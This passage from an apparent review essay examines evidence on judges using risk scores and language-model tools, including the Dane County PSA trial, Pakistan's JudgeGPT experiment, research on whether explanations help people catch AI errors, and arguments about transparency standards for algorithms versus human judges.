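| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | −0.7 points (unnecessary cash bail) |
| Signature bond, new criminal activity | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points (risky release) |

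Errors of both kinds together fell by about 1.7 points. For missed hearings, the combined errors rose by about 0.8 points. Chance could easily produce either change in groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined version of the method, and found no significant change in errors for missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The data update affected missed hearings most, lowering their overall rate from 29% to 18%.

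This method gives the change in the error rate but not the rate itself. It also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have caused trouble on a signature bond, even if cash bail did nothing to prevent it. And it assumes that the PSA affected defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be untrue if, for example, hearing their scores from a judge changed how defendants behaved.

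### Why the PSA did not reduce errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every PSA recommendation automatically. They could calculate only a range, because the trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. Even so, they found that the PSA would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. A language model tested in the judge's place also made more errors than the judge.

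The null result therefore partly reflects this particular tool and the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations. A judge who followed harsh recommendations more often would probably have made more mistakes. But when the researchers looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, they found no significant evidence that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it in the right cases.

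The trial may also have understated the PSA's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, and could have learned from the printouts which facts to emphasise in other cases. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike. The researchers assumed that earlier cases had no such effect on later ones, and Imai and colleagues found evidence consistent with this.

These are interim results from one county. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises a final report on the trial, and that final report should take precedence over the analysis of 1,891 cases. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) says that Dane County planned to print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, without waiting for the final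 report.

### Learning from lenient judges

Most courts have never randomised access to a tool, so researchers need another way to deal with missing outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges. In that study, the court assigned bail cases to judges at random, and some judges released more defendants than others. A lenient judge's cases therefore show what happens to some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed.

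Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 similar defendants:

| | Released | Missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 27 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 14 |
| Algorithm applied to the lenient judge's 90 | 70 | 10 |

For the last row, the researcher starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and has an algorithm choose the 20 with the highest predicted risk. Since they were all released, the researcher knows which of the 20 missed a hearing. If 17 did, jailing the 20 would have left 70 people free, with ten missed hearings among them. The strict judge also released 70 people, but they had 14 missed hearings, so the algorithm made the better choice of whom to jail.

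This leaves the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated their simulations with different assumptions about such defendants to see how much the results changed. They also chose a setting where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Elsewhere, a judge might jail someone for reasons unrelated to prediction, and a researcher would wrongly count the decision as a bad forecast.

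"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could reduce the crime rate, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

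These potential gains are large, but they come from a simulation in which the algorithm replaced the judge. No judge in the study received its advice, and one who did might reject it in the cases where it would have helped. The algorithm was also a more complex model than the PSA, so its success doesn't contradict the Dane County result.

### When judges override a tool

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing, mainly to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found judges often overrode its recommendations. Defendants' age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges were more lenient than the tool. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from it, which may indicate racial bias in the overrides.

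Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to avoid prison. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had correctly spotted dangers not reflected in the score, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

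Judges can also improve on a tool by overriding it. In a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used the random assignment of cases to compare 62 judges with an algorithm, and found that some judges outperformed it. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

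Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only one used it well. A court that told its judges to override less would therefore improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'. The sample of 62 judges is too small to estimate reliably how common each kind of judge is, but the results show why an override rate is a poor measure of the quality of human review.

### What the older studies found

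Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tools were associated with less incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63, and less reoffending, with an odds ratio of 0.85. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a court jails 50% of defendants, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce the share to about 39%:

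0.63 / (1 + 0.63) ≈ 0.39

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 50% to 39% would matter a great deal if the tools had caused it. It is unclear whether they did. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many studies compare a court before and after it adopted a tool. If a county adopts a score in the same year that it stops requesting cash bail for minor offences, the jail population may fall even if no judge reads the score.

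The Dane County trial avoids this problem and found almost no overall change in bail decisions. It is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the pooled figure, though it tested one tool in one place. A tool introduced with new bail rules and training could still have a larger effect than a printout alone.

### Pakistan's trial of a language model

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report the first large field experiment with a language model in a national court system. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks it a question, JudgeGPT searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question and writes an answer with footnotes to them. The experiment included 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, whom the researchers assigned at random to three groups:

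| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work and check its answers |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law, with no instruction on JudgeGPT |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Targeted training greatly increased how much judges used the tool. Compared with a control group that had no access, judges with targeted training logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts. Judges with access but only general training logged in about 10 more times than the control group and sent about 25 more prompts. Targeted training also led judges to ask more often for summaries and improvements to their own text, and to ask fewer open legal questions, where errors are harder to check.

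The best-known result is that courts closed 6.3% more cases, but this figure doesn't come from comparing the three groups. Pakistan's court records count closed cases by district, not by judge, and the available records end in 2024. The control group and the general-training group appear to have had their courses in early 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts according to the share of their judges whom they had assigned to targeted training in March 2024. After allowing for lasting differences between districts, nationwide changes from year to year, and the number of judges and vacancies, they estimated:

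extra cases closed per year = 9,239 × share of the district's judges with early training

In the median district, about 20% of judges had this training, which gives about 1,848 extra cases (9,239 × 0.20). The average district closed 29,201 cases a year, so this is a 6.3% increase.

This estimate is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomised judges. Volunteers were picked at random for early training, but the share of a district's judges who were trained early also depended on how many had volunteered. Districts with many volunteers might have been improving their courts in other ways. Mehmood and colleagues respond that districts with higher and lower shares had similar characteristics at the start and showed little difference in trend before 2024. The result also held when they left out any one region.

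The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The same formula implies that a district that trained all its judges would close about 32% more cases. The average judge in the experiment closed 115 cases a month beforehand, so each judge would close roughly 36 more a month on average. But judges with targeted training sent JudgeGPT an average of just over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, or about 22 a month. If JudgeGPT alone caused the increase, each prompt led to more than one extra closed case on average. That seems unlikely, although judges may also have applied what they learned on the course to other AI tools or to their work in general.

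In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI frequently. The experiment therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who could use other generative AI tools and often did.

### Quality and outcomes in Pakistan

Closing cases faster would be no benefit if the decisions were worse. Mehmood and colleagues found that appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell slightly in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1% of the average of 19.4. This is mildly reassuring, but the fall was not statistically significant under their strictest checks. A low appeal rate also doesn't mean the decisions are right, since losing parties may accept a wrong decision because appealing is expensive or because an AI-assisted judgment looks convincing. Higher courts take years to decide appeals, so the researchers can't yet tell whether those courts reverse these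 judgments more often.

To measure writing quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare earlier and later opinions that each judge had submitted as part of their course, without being told which was which. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 259 judges, and one of the researchers' statistical tests could not rule out zero effect. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of the comparisons. Their combined judgment matched the model's 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% rate at which they agreed with each other.

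The opinions also contained more text that detection software classed as AI-generated. They were not noticeably longer, shorter or harder to read, and the researchers found no increase in biased language about women or religion. These measures cover only how judgments are written, so they can't show whether the right party won.

The main results include no estimate of whether JudgeGPT changed who won. If an AI answer led a judge to rule for a landlord instead of a tenant, none of the reported measures would detect the change. The case would still count as closed, the opinion might score well for clarity, and the tenant might not appeal. To detect such a change, researchers would need to compare rulings in similar cases by judges with and without the tool.

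### Does the evidence rule out over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence on risk assessment instruments "does not suggest over-reliance". They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County, and Stevenson and Doleac's finding that Virginia's tool lost influence over time. The tool's influence should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

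This evidence counts against the fear that judges will simply follow a score's recommendation. In Dane County, the judge departed from the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where it was available, usually to be more lenient. But this may not hold for every tool or official, since officials who use RisCanvi in Catalonia very rarely disagree with its ratings.

The evidence is weaker on whether judges rely on a score when it is wrong. Over-reliance means that judges accept a tool's errors that they would have avoided without it, and a judge can do this in some cases while overriding the tool in many others. The Dane County judge moved towards the PSA's recommendations without a significant change in accuracy. This could mean that the PSA corrected some errors and caused about as many new ones, or that most of the changes made little difference.

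How often judges follow wrong recommendations would be a better measure of over-reliance, but nobody can calculate it fully because some outcomes are missing. If a judge follows the PSA's wrong recommendation of a signature bond, the defendant's later conduct shows the error. Over-reliance harms defendants when the judge follows a wrong recommendation of cash bail, and in those cases nobody can observe that the defendant would have caused no trouble on a signature bond.

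In the few American settings with good evidence, simple risk scores do not appear to have replaced judges' own judgment, and their average effect appears small. The evidence doesn't establish that judges can reliably tell a bad score from a good one.

### From scores to drafts and summaries

The review did not cover language models, so its conclusion about over-reliance may not apply to them. Judges might rely more on a draft or summary than on a score.

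Rejecting a score takes a bail judge almost no work, because ordering a signature bond takes about as long as ordering cash bail, but a judge who rejects a draft judgment may have to spend a day writing another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that workload affects how people respond to automated advice. A judge who has to close more than 100 cases a month has a strong reason to accept a draft that seems good enough.

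A score also doesn't change most of the information a judge has. The Dane County judge could compare the PSA with the police account and the lawyers' arguments. A judge who reads a summary instead of the documents can't make that comparison. If the summary omits something important, the judge has no recommendation to reject, so the court has no override to count. Much of the reassurance about risk scores comes from the number of overrides, which would be meaningless for summaries.

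A possible advantage of a draft is that a judge can check its reasons and citations, but trials of risk scores can't show whether judges do so.

The closest field evidence comes from records of Pakistani judges' chats with JudgeGPT. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the legal conclusion or the form of the text and asked JudgeGPT to produce or edit the wording. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the judicial work itself, by asking which decision was right or requesting reasons or a whole order with little guidance. Some judges delegated this work even though their training had warned them about false citations and told them to check the sources. The records don't show how often judges accepted a wrong answer.

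## Do explanations help a judge catch a wrong output?

The evidence so far suggests that explanations usually don't help a judge catch a wrong output. In several experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI tool's output, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations helped people catch errors when they exposed the mistake and checking them took much less work than redoing the task.

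### Accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones

An explanation can make a correct output easier to accept, and it can make a wrong one easier to reject. Overall accuracy mixes these two effects, so researchers have to look separately at cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose judges review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 of them correct:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
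|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

Explanations raise accuracy by four points here, but they also raise the share of wrong outputs that judges adopt from 40% to 60%. A court that relies on judges to catch the tool's mistakes would be less safe with explanations, even though overall accuracy had improved.

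In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI was more accurate than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if they had understood none of its explanations.

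Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 online workers they recruited either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the LSAT questions, the closest of these tasks to legal work, people alone scored 67% in a pilot and the AI scored 65%. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure. Others also saw an explanation. For the LSAT, this was a short argument that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

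Seeing the AI's answer and confidence figure made people more accurate on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions), but adding explanations brought no significant further gain. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without an explanation and 88% with one. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. This didn't happen with the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

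The researchers also added an argument for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed less often with its uncertain answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

Judges have more legal training than online workers and can spend more than a minute on a hard question. But participants in the review tasks learned after every answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such feedback.

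### Seeing the formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test the idea that an interpretable model makes mistakes easier to find. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, but only some could see the model's formula. The simplest model used only floor area and the number of bathrooms.

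People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Another apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who didn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

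The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

If the same thing happens in court, a judge might check all nine factors in a Public Safety Assessment and overlook that the defendant is seriously ill in hospital, which none of the factors covers. A note about the illness could be more useful than the table of points. These experiments did not involve decisions about defendants, so a court would need to test this before relying on it.

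### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

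In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the path was highlighted, because following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze. The benefit disappeared when the path was a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

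These experiments are good evidence that explanations can help, but every wrong answer in them came with a visible mistake. A language model can write respectable legal reasons for opposite results, so a judge may find no such mistake in a wrong draft.

The argument about effort can be turned into a rough formula. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, and d the chance that a check would reveal the error. H is how much the judge values avoiding the error, R is the trouble of departing from the tool, and k is the effort of checking. The check repays the effort when:

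q × d × (H − R) > k

The formula describes a busy judge's incentives. The judge's duty may still require a check that takes more effort than it seems to be worth. A useful explanation raises d by showing where to look for a mistake, or lowers k by making the check quicker. An explanation that merely sounds convincing lowers the judge's estimate of q, which makes the judge less likely to check.

### Making people think before they accept

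Some designs force people to think about a case before they can rely on the tool. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment on such designs, with 199 people in the analysis. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement, with reasons. In a quarter of cases, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

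Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | All cases | Cases where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and reasons shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and reasons shown after an extra step | 57% | 27% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, but people who took it still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the extra step probably also led people to reject some correct suggestions. Deciding first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking a button. Since everyone who saw a suggestion also saw reasons for it, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the suggestion.

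The AI's mistake was like leaving a decisive fact out of a summary. In its reasons, the AI compared possible replacements for an ingredient it had recognised, but didn't mention the one it had missed. The photo was on the screen the whole time, as the case file might be for a judge reading a summary, but most people who had the AI's suggestion still didn't find the ingredient it had missed.

Other evidence on deciding first is mixed. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. But in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, judging first did not protect people's final decisions from a wrong rating. Deciding first also requires the judge to study the case before using the tool, so the tool saves much less time.

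Another option is to give advice less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that advises people only when its advice is likely to help them, and found in a large experiment that this worked better than advising them on every decision. A similar system for courts would need to predict when a judge is likely to be wrong, which is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

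How much users like a design is a poor guide to how well it works. In the meal experiment, people did best when the AI's suggestions were wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. On Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions, 63% of people who saw arguments adapted to the AI's confidence found its help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence figure. The first group was not significantly more accurate. *To Trust or to Think* also cautions against testing explanations by asking people to predict the AI's output from them, because the test itself makes people more attentive. A court buying a tool should therefore ask how often users accepted its wrong outputs.

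### Written warnings

Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to address over-reliance with warnings. It allowed risk scores in sentencing if they were not the only factor determining the sentence and judges received written warnings about the tool's shortcomings, according to *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC. The law professor Danielle Citron objected that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

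*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying who would reoffend.

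Using plain language in the warnings and adding that the predictions had low accuracy made essentially no difference. The required warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when people saw the prediction before making their own decision. People followed the advice significantly less only when the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. This made matters worse, because people rejected the advice more often when it was closer to the truth.

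A general warning gives a judge a reason to distrust every score, but no way to tell which scores are wrong. In the formula, it raises the judge's estimate of q without making errors easier to find or checks quicker. The study's results may not apply directly to Wisconsin, because the participants were lay people deciding on bail and the court's rule applies to judges passing sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice and how those responses vary between judges and settings.

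### A page reference or a confidence figure

Suppose a language model recommends dismissing an employee's claim because she filed it two months late. One version adds only "Confidence: 92%". Another adds: "Time runs from the date of the dismissal letter (*Marsh v. Dell*, page 14). The letter is dated 3 March (file, page 41)."

In this invented example, the tool has misdescribed the case. On page 14, the court held that the time limit runs from the day the employee reads the letter. This employee was in hospital until May, so her claim is in time.

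A judge with the page references can look up both pages in five minutes and find the mistake. A judge with only the confidence figure has to research the time limit and read the file, which takes three hours. If the confidence figure is calibrated, the chance of an error is 8%. Suppose the judge would spend ten hours, or 600 minutes, to avoid wrongly dismissing a claim, and that departing from the draft is no trouble:

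| | Page references | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the check reveals an error | 50% | 90% |
| Value of checking | 0.08 × 0.5 × 600 = 24 minutes | 0.08 × 0.9 × 600 ≈ 43 minutes |
| Time needed to check | 5 minutes | 180 minutes |

The three-hour check is more thorough, but a busy judge has little incentive to do it. The page references make a less thorough check worth doing.

This changes if a judge who rejects the draft must spend nine hours writing a new judgment. Finding an error is then worth only one hour to the judge, and the value of looking up the references drops to 0.08 × 0.5 × 60, or 2.4 minutes, which is less than even a five-minute check takes. Good explanations can therefore fail because of the judge's workload, or because of rules that make disagreement harder, as RisCanvi's approval rule does.

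*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, reports a bail experiment in which paying people to be right did not change how they used a tool's advice, but paying them to follow it did. Courts don't pay judges to agree with a tool, but a court that criticised judges for overriding one would give them a similar incentive.

The judge also needs time and legal knowledge to see that page 14 doesn't support the draft. Training, such as the JudgeGPT course in Pakistan, can't give judges more time to check.

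Even a careful judge who checks every page reference can miss what the draft leaves out. If the draft cites only pages 14 and 41 of the file, but page 88 records that the employer agreed to extend the deadline, a judge who looks up only the cited pages won't find the agreement. References that the judge doesn't look up may do harm by making the draft seem well supported.

A confidence figure can still help decide which of many drafts to check first, although it doesn't identify the likely mistake in any of them. The figure has to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their review model's confidence figures before using them, because the original figures were a poor guide to its accuracy.

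### Explanations for other readers

A judge uses an explanation to decide whether to accept an output. Parties, appeal courts and auditors use explanations for other purposes, so one that doesn't help the judge may still help them.

The employee in the example needs to know which facts and legal points to challenge. She has more reason than the judge to look up page 14, because she will lose her claim if the draft is wrong, and she already knows when she read the letter. The page references could therefore lead to a correction even if the judge never checks them, but only if the employee sees them in time to respond.

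An appeal court needs the judge's own reasons because it reviews the judge's ruling, not the model's recommendation. The model's draft could still help the appeal court find out whether a mistake came from the model, but the trial court would have to keep the draft the judge saw, since running the model again might produce different reasons.

An auditor looks for faults that affect many cases. In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's formula helped the researchers find one. The formula put a high value on every extra bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would overprice and used them as tests. But seeing the same formula made participants worse at correcting individual prices.

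Auditors also depend more on faithful explanations than judges do. A judge can reject the draft because page 14 contradicts it, whether or not that page influenced the model's recommendation. An auditor who wants to know which other claims the model would wrongly dismiss has to find out what caused the recommendation.

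## Why ask a model to be understandable when judges are opaque too?

Judges can't report everything that caused their decisions, so opacity alone is a weak reason to keep a model out of court. There are still good grounds for asking more of a model than of a judge. Most of them support requiring testing, stated reasons that people can check, or a person who is accountable for the result. Only the need to repair a malfunction clearly requires an explanation of what happened inside the model.

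### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators expect more from algorithms than any human decision-maker can supply. One of their examples is a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in fields such as law, even if those systems were less accurate.

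A judge who refuses bail gives a few sentences of reasons, and the defendant doesn't expect a description of the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of explanation using three levels described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The physical level covers what a thing is made of, the design level covers how its parts work together, and the intentional level covers beliefs and aims. "She refused bail because she believed he would threaten a witness" is an intentional explanation. It leaves out most of the causes of her decision, but the defendant can learn from it why he lost and what to dispute.

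The reasons a judge gives may be untrue. People are often mistaken about their own motives, and they can invent a sensible reason afterwards without noticing. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the law should ask for the same kind of explanation of a model's decisions that it accepts from people, and should not treat access to the model's inner workings as the ideal. They still support a legal right to an explanation.

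In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill disputes the second premise.

The case for accepting an opaque model is stronger when the model is accurate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. If tests showed that an opaque bail tool made fewer mistakes than judges, a court that rejected it because no one could explain its outputs would jail some people who could safely have gone home.

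### What judges cite and what they use

Research on bail supports the first premise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) in which a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants. The rule was noncompensatory, meaning that one factor can decide the outcome and nothing else can outweigh it. For example, a court following such a rule might restrict the defendant if the prosecution opposes release, whatever the defence says about his job or family.

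In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Dhami then studied real bail decisions in two British courts. She compared how well a simple rule and a more complex model based on due process predicted the decisions. The simple rule did better in both courts. The judges relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami called "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

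Magistrates' decisions were also inconsistent. The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* reports that Dhami gave more than 80 magistrates 27 invented cases, plus copies of seven of them with only the name changed. About two-thirds decided at least one copy differently from the original, although they were highly confident in their decisions. If each magistrate had the same chance r of repeating any decision, then r⁷ = 1/3 and r is about 0.85, so roughly one decision in seven would have changed. Most English magistrates are volunteers without legal qualifications, and professional judges may be more consistent.

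Written judgments have a similar problem. American federal courts decide whether consumers are likely to confuse two trademarks by weighing a list of factors, which differs across the thirteen circuits, or appeal regions. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, examined 331 opinions and concluded that a few factors were decisive and the rest were "at best redundant and at worst irrelevant". According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, courts claimed to apply up to thirteen factors but appeared to use two, the similarity of the marks and how closely related the goods were. They report similar patterns in disputes over fair use of copyright works and over lawyers' fees in class actions.

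These studies don't prove how any judge reached a decision, because a rule can predict a decision without being the one the judge used. Beebe also had to rely on the judges' own findings about each factor, and a judge who has already chosen the winner may find that every factor favors that side. Tushnet calls this a "stampede" in her notes on a talk by Beebe, *Barton Beebe and discussion on dilution* (2006), and points out that he looked only at reported cases. If judges do this, it is harder to be sure which two factors were decisive, but the opinions are also an even worse guide to what moved the judge.

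Judges therefore share a fault with the language models that named the right article of the European Convention but often gave the same verdict when researchers switched the article. Judges are also open to irrelevant influences such as anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases that found extreme differences between judges who were assigned cases at random. In the bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues used, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The most likely explanation is that the model kept the judges' general approach but left out some of their inconsistency.

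In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that participants nevertheless demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Emma Young's (2022) summary of the work, the researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. A preference based on this mistake isn't a good basis for a legal rule, so the case for holding algorithms to a stricter standard needs other support.

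### When a track record is enough

The aspirin comparison depends on being able to see results. A patient knows whether the headache has gone, but a wrongly jailed defendant can't prove what he would have done if released. Researchers can still estimate a bail tool's accuracy, with some difficulty. When a language model drafts a judgment on a disputed point of law, there may be no agreed answer to test the draft against, so results can't justify trusting the model on that task in the same way.

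Accuracy is also an average across cases. Suppose an opaque tool decides 95 of 100 claims correctly and a judge gets 90 right. Before knowing anything about their own cases, all 100 claimants should prefer the tool. But it will still decide five claims wrongly, and a claimant who wrongly loses needs a way to show that the tool made a mistake in her case, despite its overall record. She can do this if the court tells her which dates and time limit the decision rests on, whereas the model's internal calculations would be of little use to her.

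Muralidharan and Savulescu argue on similar grounds that there are better ways to promote fairness, trust and contestability than revealing an algorithm's inner workings. Their position is close to that of Zerilli and colleagues, who accept that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. A good track record can justify using a tool, but the people it misjudges still need to be given reasons.

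How much a court gives up by requiring an interpretable model also varies. It gives up little with scores based on criminal records, where simple formulas do about as well as complex models. But no interpretable model can draft like a language model, so requiring one for drafting would in effect ban language models, and the double-standard argument is much stronger there.

### Reasons that commit a judge

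A judge's published reasons are useful even when they leave out some of the causes of the decision. Suppose a judge dismisses an employee's claim as late, writing that the time limit runs from the date on the dismissal letter. The employee can appeal on the ground that it runs from the day she read the letter. If the judge later allows another employee's claim by counting from the day of reading, the losing employer can quote the earlier ruling and ask what is different. Both can make these challenges without knowing whether the judge was tired or disliked the first claimant.

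A language model that writes the same sentence has made no such commitment. It may state the opposite rule in its next answer, as models did when Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeated their questions. A judge who adopts and signs the sentence does make the commitment. This reply is therefore an objection to letting a model decide alone, but a much weaker one to letting a model help a judge, provided the judge has checked the reasons.

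The commitment is also weaker than it looks. A test with thirteen factors gives a judge plenty of room to explain either result, and a ruling on one set of marks does little to determine the ruling on the next. Publishing reasons makes it possible to correct an error, but someone still has to notice the error and be able to afford an appeal. Few cases in the Pakistani trial courts were appealed.

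### One error in thousands of cases

In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) argues that human and machine bias are not equally problematic, partly because AI can magnify a risk in a way that an individual judge cannot.

Suppose a court system decides 500 claims each year by employees who were in hospital when their dismissal letters arrived. Its 100 judges share the claims equally, and ten of them misread the time limit, so about 50 claimants lose wrongly each year. Now suppose all the judges rely on one model, and there is a 10% chance that it contains the same misreading. The expected number of wrong rulings is still 50 (0.10 × 500), but there is a 90% chance that nobody loses wrongly and a 10% chance that all 500 do.

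The error would also be harder to notice if every judge followed the same faulty draft, because their rulings would not conflict. When judges apply different rules, lawyers see the conflict and an appeal court can settle it.

But repetition also makes a fault easier to correct. Once someone finds it, the supplier can fix it for every court at once, whereas the ten judges would each have to change their minds. Zerilli and colleagues make a related point about prejudice, which often persists in people despite evidence against it. They think bias in AI is easier to fix because its main source, faulty data, lies outside the system's own structure. This is too optimistic for a trained model because, by their own account, training adjusts the weights of the connections inside the network, so bias in the data becomes part of the system. A developer can retrain the model, but only after discovering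 the problem.

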